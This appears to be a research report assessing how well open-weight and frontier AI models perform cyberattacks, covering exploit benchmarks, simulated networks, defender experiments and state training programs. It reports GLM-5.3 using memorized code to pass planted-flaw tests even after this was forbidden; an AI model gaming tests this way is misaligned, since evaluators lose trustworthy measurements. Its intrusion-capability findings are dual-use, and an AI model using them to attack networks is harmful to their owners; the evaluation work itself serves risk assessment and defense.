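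Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 in August, says it built the model on GLM-5.2's base and got all of the improvement from further post-training. Z.ai measured the improvement itself.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a described flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress toward exploiting browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Finished exploits, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
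| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long tasks in a computer terminal | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

Accounts of how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 differ. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated security model and that the skill emerged from longer and more varied programming practice. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles most of this, reporting that Z.ai deliberately added data and environments for finding flaws but did not intend the model to become so much better at exploiting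 them.

If that account is right, the model improved most at a security skill that Z.ai wasn't aiming for. GLM-5.3 finished more than three times as many exploits as GLM-5.2 in the two-hour test, while its score on CyberGym, which measures something closer to the intended skill, rose by only seven points. CyberGym had less room for improvement, but the model's failures there still fell by only about a third. The programming scores in the table also rose a lot. This pattern fits the view that hacking skill follows general capability, though practice at finding flaws probably helps with exploiting them too.

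GLM-5.3's higher ExploitBench score doesn't by itself show that the model completes twice as many attacks, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's test, but when the American and British AI safety institutes tested it in July, it didn't reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, without their safeguards, did so on 20 tasks on average. According to noze, models also often earn credit on ExploitBench through a different flaw from the intended one. The count of finished exploits on ExploitGym is better evidence of a real improvement.

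These comparisons hold the base model constant, but not the compute. Post-training on long programming tasks, with many attempts at each, can use a very large amount of compute. If Z.ai spent even a tenth as much compute on it as on GLM-5's pretraining, that would be about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training. The GLM models are good evidence that a developer can greatly improve an existing base model's hacking skill, but weak evidence that it can do so with little compute.

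### Why the small specialists gained so much and gpt-oss so little

Training on a few hundred puzzles barely improved OpenAI's gpt-oss, while similar or smaller efforts greatly improved other models. The studies differ in the amount of data, the models' earlier training and the breadth of the tasks, and some of these differences explain the results better than others.

The amount of data is the weakest explanation for why CTF-Dojo's model gained about ten points on average and OpenAI's gained nothing measurable. Zhuo and colleagues took their 486 records from 274 capture-the-flag puzzles that their teacher models had solved, and OpenAI trained on 264, so the number of puzzles can't explain the difference.

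The training method doesn't explain it either. Zhuo and colleagues trained their model on stronger models' successful solutions, whereas OpenAI's main experiment used trial and error. Trial and error can't teach a model to solve a puzzle it always fails, because every attempt gets the same score. But OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions, which added no more than four points.

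The models' starting points are a better explanation, because gpt-oss had probably had far more reinforcement learning than Qwen3.

A well-trained model can still improve. Z.ai had trained GLM-5 in more than 10,000 software environments, yet the score rose by another 25 points with GLM-5.1. It seems more likely that 264 mostly easy puzzles were too few, and too unlike the test, to teach gpt-oss what it still lacked. The amount of data therefore matters even for a model that is already good, though it doesn't explain the contrast with CTF-Dojo.

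The breadth of the task best explains the size of the gains, which were smaller on broader and harder tests. PrivEsc-LLM gained 52.5 points on scenarios that mostly matched its practice. Yang and colleagues' model gained 28.5 points on one type of task across many different programs. CTF-Dojo's largest model gained 9.9 points on a mixture of puzzles, and gpt-oss gained almost nothing on professional puzzles in several subjects. The ordering is only suggestive because these studies started from different models, but it holds for models from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters.

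The studies may not conflict on the hardest puzzles. CTF-Dojo's largest model went from solving 2 of the 40 professional puzzles (5.0%) to solving 7 (17.5%). Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had solved 5, three more than the 32-billion-parameter version. If chance can put a weaker model three puzzles ahead, a gain of five is weak evidence of new skill. Most of CTF-Dojo's reliable improvement came on the high-school puzzles, and OpenAI didn't use puzzles of that level in its final test.

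Broad skill therefore seems to need a much better base model or far more practice than either team provided, and that practice may not have to be about security.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly cheap experiment. They would take one model at three stages of training, such as GLM-5's base model before any post-training, GLM-5, and GLM-5.1, and fine-tune each on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 verified records of security work, and separately on the same numbers of ordinary programming records. They would then test the 18 fine-tuned models and the three originals in the same harness with the same time limit. The tests would cover types of flaw that appear in the security training records, types that don't, and a cyber range.

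If the starting point matters most, the same security records should help the base model a lot and GLM-5.1 very little. If breadth is the obstacle, all three models should improve on the practiced types and hardly at all on the others, however many records they get. If the models need more data, scores on the unpracticed types should keep rising between 500 and 50,000 records. If hacking skill follows general capability, the programming records should raise hacking scores about as much as the security records do. Researchers would need to repeat each test several times, since a difference of a few points is often noise.

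If each record is 100,000 tokens long and the researchers make three passes through the data, the largest run would take about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and all 18 runs together about 2.4 × 10^22. An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 13,000 hours for all of them, which would cost about $60,000 at $4.50 an hour. Testing would cost extra, and Z.ai would have to supply the base model if it hasn't published it. The hardest part would probably be collecting 50,000 verified security records. *Cyber-Zero* used less than a fifth as many and verified none of them.

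## Whether narrow test results carry over to real intrusions

The three views also disagree about how much we can learn from a narrow test. People who stress practice material expect the separate skills of small specialized models to add up, so a model trained on every stage of an intrusion would be a capable attacker. People who stress general capability expect such a model to fail once the stages depend on one another. Tests on simulated networks are the best evidence, but nearly all have used large general models.

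### What a test would have to show

A model has dangerous intrusion capability if it can complete every stage of an attack on a real organization. Narrow tests make each stage easier than it is in practice.

| Stage | What a test would have to show | What narrow tests usually do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | The model finds a usable weakness that nobody has described to it | Describe the flaw, or guarantee that there is one |
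| Building an exploit | The exploit works on current software with its protections on | Use older flaws, and often accept a crash |
| Moving through the network | The model chooses its own route from the first machine to a valuable one | Start and finish on one machine |
| Staying undetected | The model reaches its target before defenders notice and stop it | Leave out the defenders |

The model would also have to do all this in one continuous attempt and succeed often enough to justify the cost. These requirements apply to a model working alone. A model that fails at one stage can still be dangerous if a skilled team does the rest.

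*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026) measured how much hints affect test results. It tested how models break in using 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and what they do next using eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best of six leading systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, solved 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks when given only an address to start from. With concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

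The systems often missed hidden parts of a website, failed partway through long attacks and set off decoy machines meant to catch intruders. They also found some real flaws that the researchers had not planted. A model can therefore score twice as high when it is told where to look as it would without that help, even though the underlying skill is real.

### The British comparison of open and closed models

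Developers of specialized models largely depend on the best open-weight models as a starting point. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares these models with the leading closed ones on narrow tasks and in a simulated network. It therefore also shows how well results on the narrow tasks predict results in the network.

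The narrow part had 70 tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. AISI graded 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier.

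The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, dropped further between the narrow tasks and the network. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new.

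These results favor the view that long attacks need something narrow tests don't measure, but AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking technique or lost track of a long plan. The three views differ on this point, since more security data could supply a missing technique but might do little to help a model keep track of a long plan.

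The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The underestimate may be more than slight, since Tencent's harness added about 15 points to GLM-5.1's CyberGym score. AISI also notes that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests were easier for every model than a well-defended network would be.

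### Other estimates of the gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's hacking ability as level with Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of difficult CTF puzzles, it scored 39.3%, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview.

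To reach a single estimate, CAISI used a statistical method from school testing. It gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A single number describes a model's ability well only if all the tasks draw on the same ability. If a model can be good at puzzles and bad at long attacks, the estimate depends on which tests the evaluator included. CAISI included no cyber range, so its four-month estimate supports AISI's result on narrow tasks but is weak evidence about attacks on networks.

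CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a private software engineering benchmark that developers could not have trained on, and the model did much worse than Opus 4.6. Some of its strength on public tests may therefore come from training on similar material.

*Open-weight models*, by the AI research organization Epoch AI, estimates that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of them about building exploits.

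| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Exploit building and CTFs | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of about 15 benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

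Epoch AI used a different set of tests, so the last row doesn't mean that open-weight models are falling behind. The closed models also improved abruptly in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it can't predict from its estimates whether open-weight models will make the same jump. It had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

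The best evidence that an open-weight model can do real damage at one stage of an intrusion comes from a separate Epoch AI study of Firefox. Firefox's developers publish repairs for flaws before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits worked on software that people were using, so this result is much closer to a real attack than a benchmark score is. But the published repairs showed where the flaws were, and the study covers only the exploit stage.

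### Long attacks and memorized code

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth on short tasks as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which consists of attacks with many dependent stages, while the three closed models did better. GLM-5.2 often finished scouting the network or an early exploit but failed to build on that progress. Irregular attributes these failures more to weak sustained execution than to a lack of hacking technique.

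GLM-5.3 did better, completing 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Z.ai had changed only the post-training, so post-training can improve a model's performance in long attacks, at least when a large developer does it. The result is still well short of GPT-6 Astra's average success rate of 59% on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3's count also includes any scenario it completed even once.

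The cheating in Pogorelec's title refers to other tests, in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Those tests had no rule against this, but when Irregular forbade it in separate tests, the model still repeatedly reproduced memorized code and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorized code.

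Having memorized a program helps a model much more in a test with planted flaws than in a real search. In the test, the model can compare the altered program with the original it memorized, and the difference is the flaw. A real flaw is usually in the original, so the model has no clean version to compare it with, and it won't have memorized a company's private code. Success rates in such tests may therefore overstate how well a model, general or specialized, can find new flaws.

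Exploit tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the newer flaws may be harder, and the model may also have learned about the older ones in training. The lower score still reflects real skill. SecurityWeek reports that Astra found two unknown flaws by itself during tests on recently disclosed ones.

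### Cheap models and repeated attempts

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, argues that a cheap model can make up for weaker ability with more tries. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) compares the strongest models in several price categories, including GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that because cheaper models can run for longer, "they come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". He says this didn't work six months earlier because an open-source model would get lost on a long task.

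Ziegler's second point means that repeated runs help only above a certain level of general ability, much like the minimum Provos found for the models in his harness. At AISI's prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times on The Last Ones for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but could not run GLM-5.2 even twice. If V4-Pro always stalls at the same step, all 71 runs will end there, a problem OpenAI's retry estimate for gpt-oss also allowed for.

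Repetition works best offline, on a private copy of a program, where nobody notices the failures. But XBOW's tests of attacks on web applications suggest that models do worse offline. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 had done with it. Access to the running system mattered more than access to the code, and Mythos Preview did much worse without the running system. An attacker can install a copy of a commercial product or an open-source program and interact with it, but usually can't install a copy of a bank's own website.

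On a live system, every attempt is also a chance to get caught. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of getting the attacker noticed and shut out, and that nothing changes between attempts. The attacker's chance of success before that happens is

p ÷ (p + d).

A weak model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will eventually succeed if nobody is watching. If each attempt also carries a 20% chance of getting shut out, its overall chance is only 20%, however many attempts it is allowed. A strong model with a 50% chance per attempt and the same risk of getting shut out has a 71% chance overall. This calculation overstates the weak model's chance, because a weak model tends to repeat its mistakes while the defenders become more alert.

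How reliable a model needs to be depends on the attacker. A criminal gang with a hundred similar targets could accept a 20% chance of success at each and get into about twenty. A state that wants to get into one particular ministry can't spread its risk this way, so it has much more reason to want a model that succeeds on the first few attempts.

The risk of getting caught also differs greatly between organizations. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked two infrastructure organizations at the same time using the same methods. Staff at one disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. CISA's team eventually took over the Windows networks of both, so fast detection doesn't always stop skilled attackers.

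In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested how an active defender affects an AI attacker. The researchers, most of them at the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack several simulated networks, first alone and then against a second copy of Opus 4.6 acting as defender.

| Network | Attacker alone | Attacker against an Opus 4.6 defender |
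|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | Took over 11 machines in 4 hours | Took over 6 machines in 12 hours |
| Military exercise | Took over 16 machines | None |

The zeros in the first two rows come from setups in which the defenders could protect every machine. With a defender on only one of the six machines, the attacker captured four flags. In the military exercise, the attacker set off more than 4,000 alerts within 32 minutes, and the defender had shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. An attacker that relied on many attempts would probably be even easier to spot.

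In the company and military networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start and administrator access to every machine. Each setup ran only once or a few times. The results are good evidence that success on an undefended range can disappear once a defender is present, but they don't show how a typical company would fare.

### The frontier models on harder ranges

The strongest general models have improved quickly on AISI's ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that it finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A later version finished 6 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that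 no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, reliability per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% for completed runs to go from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. That difference would barely show up in a test of single tasks. Models tend to stall at particular steps, so the real relationship between reliability per step and completed runs is less smooth.

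AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model starts without a password and is told only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

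*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its finished runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both Astra models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

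An attacker who could use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards would have little reason to spend weeks retrying with a cheaper, weaker model to save part of $168. Retrying with a cheaper model makes more sense for an attacker who can't get that access, because OpenAI limits what its public version will do, and AISI ran its tests with those limits switched off.

Zero Energy tests finding a way in and moving through a network far better than any narrow test does, but has several gaps. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they effectively started with a foothold in the network, though without a password. According to Zorz, the software also lacked the latest security updates, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the network was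 small, with no cloud services or real users.

Most importantly, the range had automatic security software but no security team, human or AI. A competent team would have a long time to notice an intruder during a 15-hour run. The test therefore doesn't show whether either model could take over a network where people respond. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

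### Small specialized models on whole networks

The studies of PrivEsc-LLM, CTF-Dojo and CyberFactory did not include tests on a full cyber range. PrivEsc-LLM had at most 20 rounds of commands on one machine, a far shorter task than Zero Energy, on which GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens. Hackphyr, the 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, attacked networks, but in a much simpler simulation.

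The closest published test is of alias2-mini, a small security model that companies can run on their own hardware. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested it and Opus 4.6 as attackers, using the same harness for both. On Dante, a commercial practice network of 15 machines (unrelated to Outflank's model), alias2-mini captured 1 of 27 flags in nearly eight hours, and Opus 4.6 captured 14 in about the same time. On eight other networks, with an hour for each, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 67.

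This result supports the view that hacking skill follows general capability, but it comes from one model. The researchers didn't test alias2-mini's base model, so their results can't show whether its security training helped. A stronger small model, or one trained on long attacks, might do much better.

As a defender, alias2-mini did well on routine work. On the 6- and 30-machine networks, it blocked the attacker as completely as Opus 4.6 did when it could protect every machine, and it finished its first round of protective changes faster. On the company network, it noticed the attacker about ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did. But it left default passwords in place and then locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender. A small specialist may therefore carry out familiar procedures as well as a large model but choose badly among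 them, which would hurt an attacker at least as much as a defender.

The lack of evidence matters because the argument that a small developer could use little compute to train a model that takes over a network combines results from different experiments. The studies in which security training took very little compute tested one stage of an attack or a set of separate puzzles, while the models that took over whole networks were large general ones. The argument therefore assumes that the separate skills combine, and the alias2-mini result is weak evidence that they don't. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring, though, because a state or criminal group that built such a model would have good reason not to publish it.

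Researchers could narrow this gap using AgentCyberRange and the set of eight networks, which are open to anyone. A team could run a specialized model, the base model it was trained from and a large open-weight model in the same harness, with defenders active. It could also test a system in which the large model plans the attack and passes single steps to several specialists. If this system got much further than the large model alone, that would show that separately trained skills can be combined. Running the models would cost little, since a full run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 at list price.

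## Who can obtain the data, environments and expertise

Outflank's whole training run for its malware-writing model would have cost about $2,500 at $4.50 an hour for an H100. A state or firm with that much money could still lack records of successful attacks, realistic networks to practice on, or people who can build and score tasks. Anyone can download the simplest practice material, but governments and a few companies hold most of what a model would need to learn long attacks.

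### Flaws, exploits and records of attacks

Public material covers the early stages of an intrusion well. The archive of capture-the-flag challenges behind CTF-Dojo, competitors' write-ups, and collections of patched vulnerabilities such as ARVO are all openly available. Small university teams have trained models almost entirely on this material.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), Terry Zhuo (who also led the CTF-Dojo project), Ding and colleagues write that public databases list flaws, but that complex attacks on real systems are hard to study because releasing the details may raise ethical problems. Labeling malware and flaws also takes much more time and expertise than labeling images. Public records usually describe a program's flaw and how its makers fixed it, but they rarely explain how an intruder got from the flaw to a valuable machine,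 which a model needs to learn a whole attack.

States also collect zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, intelligence agencies and military hackers spend millions of dollars and thousands of hours on them. These stockpiles are probably more useful for attacking than for training, since a model can learn much the same thing from a flaw repaired years ago as from an unreported one. A state's private advantage in training is more likely to come from finished exploits that defeat current protections and from logs of its own operations.

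Security firms collect private data as a by-product of their work. Cantina, an American company, sells a system called Apex that attacks customers' websites with their permission. Keshkamat's *Apex Field Report* counts 4,032 findings from 612 live applications between April 8 and July 17, 2026. Even if only a quarter of those were real flaws, Cantina would have gained about 1,000 examples from live systems. Customers might not let a company train on such data, but that would not stop an attacker who collected it without permission.

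AI companies hold the largest sets of practice environments. Z.ai used a larger and more varied set for GLM-5.3 than for its predecessor, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but did not disclose the training data. People who download an open-weight model therefore get the skills it learned in those environments but not the environments themselves, so they can't easily extend the training in the same way.

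### China's reporting law and practice networks

China has a legal route to new security flaws that other large states lack. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* explains that a 2021 regulation requires people who discover a flaw to report it to the industry ministry within two days. The Record reports that companies in China must do this before they repair or publish the flaw, and that a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the information then reaches state-sponsored hackers. The United States decides case by case whether to disclose flaws its agencies find, and generally favors disclosure.

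China's government disputes this account of the law. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Bloomberg, in remarks carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that the rules exist to prevent leaks and explicitly support reporting flaws to the makers of affected products, including foreign ones. Recorded Future describes a ban on disclosure to foreign entities. Both can be right if the ban exempts the product's maker, but a government ministry still learns of the flaw within two days.

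China also has people who are unusually skilled at finding software flaws. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* finds that a small group of researchers accounts for much of the country's success at finding flaws in important foreign products, and that they work at the companies that pass the most flaws to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. These researchers could write difficult training tasks and check the answers, though nobody has published evidence that they do.

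The most detailed evidence about practice networks comes from leaked files about Expedition Cloud, a cyber range built by the Chinese company CyberPeace. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* reports that the range holds copies of the "real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina, including power and transportation networks. One team scouts the copy, and a second team attacks it. The files describe no role for defenders. NetAskari's *Critical strike*, the first report on the leak, adds that the client asked for a library of templates for building such targets and capacity for 300 users.

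The system records network traffic, machine activity and every decision the teams make, so analysts can replay an attack and compare repeated runs. According to The Record, the logs are the main product of an exercise, ahead of any skill the operators gain. Such records are close to what a developer would need to fine-tune a model on long attacks. As a rough illustration, 300 users in teams of ten, with each team running one exercise a week, would produce about 1,500 records a year, about three times the 486 that Zhuo's team used for CTF-Dojo.

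The files do not show that anyone has trained a model on these logs. The connection to AI comes from outside experts interviewed by The Record. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, thinks the aim is to automate attacks, and Allar Vallaots, who helps run the Estonian range used for a NATO exercise, thinks AI could find attack paths faster than people. Both inferences are reasonable, but the design dates from around 2021, before language models could do this work. The client is also uncertain. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, based on references and a contact list in the files, but The Record reports that the documents don't identify the authority that ordered the system.

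Other Chinese programs are better documented but less closely tied to offense. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the military, companies and civilians share some cyber ranges, and that some of these let people practice on critical infrastructure. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* traces a series of contests for software that automatically finds, repairs and exploits flaws. A military university won the first contest in 2017, and a laboratory under the armed forces' equipment department was running its own by 2021. Alibaba's security laboratory has also trained a specialized model using synthetic security data at every stage from additional pretraining to reinforcement learning, according to the *XekRung Technical Report* (2026).

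China therefore has all the inputs to train a strong model for cyberattacks: a supply of new flaws, copies of foreign networks, logs of practice attacks, experts, and a company that trains security models. No public document shows a single program that combines them.

### American and allied programs

American documents discuss AI more openly but give less information about practice material. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense organization, requested $138 million for its AI program in the 2027 budget, up from $5 million the year before. The plans include automating offensive work, such as choosing targets and planning missions, and separately mention model training. The command expects the amount to fall to $47 million by 2030.

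The command also intends to use its own records. MeriTalk reports that the program's first budget included standards for sorting and tagging operational data so that AI tools can use it. General Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence agency, told senators that the side quickest to collect data, build models and update them gains the advantage (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

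These documents show that the United States is spending money on AI for offensive operations and preparing operational data for it, but not that it is training a model to break into networks. "Model training" in a budget could mean a system that sorts intelligence reports, and the command also plans to buy access to commercial language models. An agency that can use an unrestricted version of a leading company's model may see little reason to train a small one, except for work on computers that can't connect to the company's servers.

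Other American agencies are working on ranges and on recording expertise. The Army has asked companies for GHOSTCREW, an AI assistant for its authorized attackers that would store lessons learned and simulate the results of using a tool (OrangeSlices AI's *Army RFP*). It also wants AI to generate realistic traffic for its training network, according to HigherGov. Without other traffic, an intruder can't practice hiding. In April 2026 the agency that runs the military's computer networks announced that it would buy RangeGPT, which uses AI to design ranges (Govly's *Sole Source Procurement for Circadence RangeGPT and Range Conductor Cyber Range Software* (2026)).

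Allied programs with published descriptions mostly train defenders. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* lists work by NATO, a Western defense research partnership, and a British program that ran from 2021 to 2025. The American entry, *CASTLE*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, builds realistic networks, trains defending agents in them by reinforcement learning, and plans to release its datasets publicly. Training defenders requires a simulated attacker, so much of the same software could train an attacking agent instead.

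### What practice environments cost

Companies that build reinforcement learning environments rarely publish prices, so government grants are the best public guide to what security environments cost. The main grant in DARPA's CASTLE program is worth $6.89 million over four years, according to *DARPA CASTLE*, a page by vardhah, one of the program's researchers. The University of Virginia's part of the program received $2.15 million for 2023 to 2027 (University of Virginia's *RAMPART*).

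These sums are large compared with the cost of compute. At $4.50 an hour, $6.89 million would rent H100s for about 1.5 million hours, which is roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP at half their top speed. That is about three times the strictest proposed cap, for the price of one program to build realistic networks and train agents in them. The comparison overstates the cost of environments, because the grant also pays for research on training methods and lasts four years. But it suggests that compute is a small part of the cost of training agents for long attacks.

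Simple environments are also getting cheaper, since software can now generate many of them. A realistic company network has many more parts to get right, including its traffic and defenders, and a developer needs many different networks to keep a model from memorizing one. Tools like RangeGPT might make these networks cheaper to build, and a state that has already scouted a foreign network can copy it.

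### Companies' specialized models

Several companies now publish specialized models, and their results indicate how much private data adds. In October 2026 Cantina released apex-flash-1, which it trained by reinforcement learning with Yeta Labs. Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), an AI-written French news report, gives the details. The model has 321 billion parameters, uses about 18 billion of them for each token, and is based on GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter open-weight model from Z.ai. Cantina trained it on 150 tasks built from 50 real flaws, mostly errors in website access control, and tested it on 60 tasks built from 20 other flaws.

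| Model | Tasks solved, out of 60 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 43 | $74.68 |
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | $2.38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, before security training | 36 | $4.56 |

The specialized model came close to Opus 5 at about a thirtieth of the cost, but most of that result comes from its base model, which already solved 36 tasks. Training added four, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, especially since each flaw appears in three versions. The clearer benefit is that training halved the cost. Cantina's own staff chose the test and the kind of flaw, so the gap might differ for other kinds.

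Cisco's Antares models are far smaller, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and all start from IBM's Granite 4.0. According to its model card, the smallest, fdtn-ai's *antares-350m*, was trained on eight H100s with a proprietary collection of security reasoning, code searches and programs containing known flaws. The models' only task is to name the files in a program that are likely to contain a given type of flaw, using at most 15 commands. Cisco tested them on 500 tasks of its own. In the table, precision is the share of named files that were right, and recall is the share of flawed files that the model named. The overall score combines the two for each task, then averages across tasks.

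| Model | Precision | Recall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.131 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| GPT-5 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

A 3-billion-parameter model almost tied with GPT-5.5, and specialized training raised the smallest model's score from 0.001. But the test favors the specialists, because a model that runs out of commands without submitting files scores zero, and Cisco's training rewarded valid submissions. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in time, which would also help explain why GPT-5, a strong general model, did worse than Gemma. Even the best models missed nearly four in five of the flawed files. Cisco reports that the smallest model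 does best on flaws with a recognizable pattern in the text and poorly on those that require understanding what the code does.

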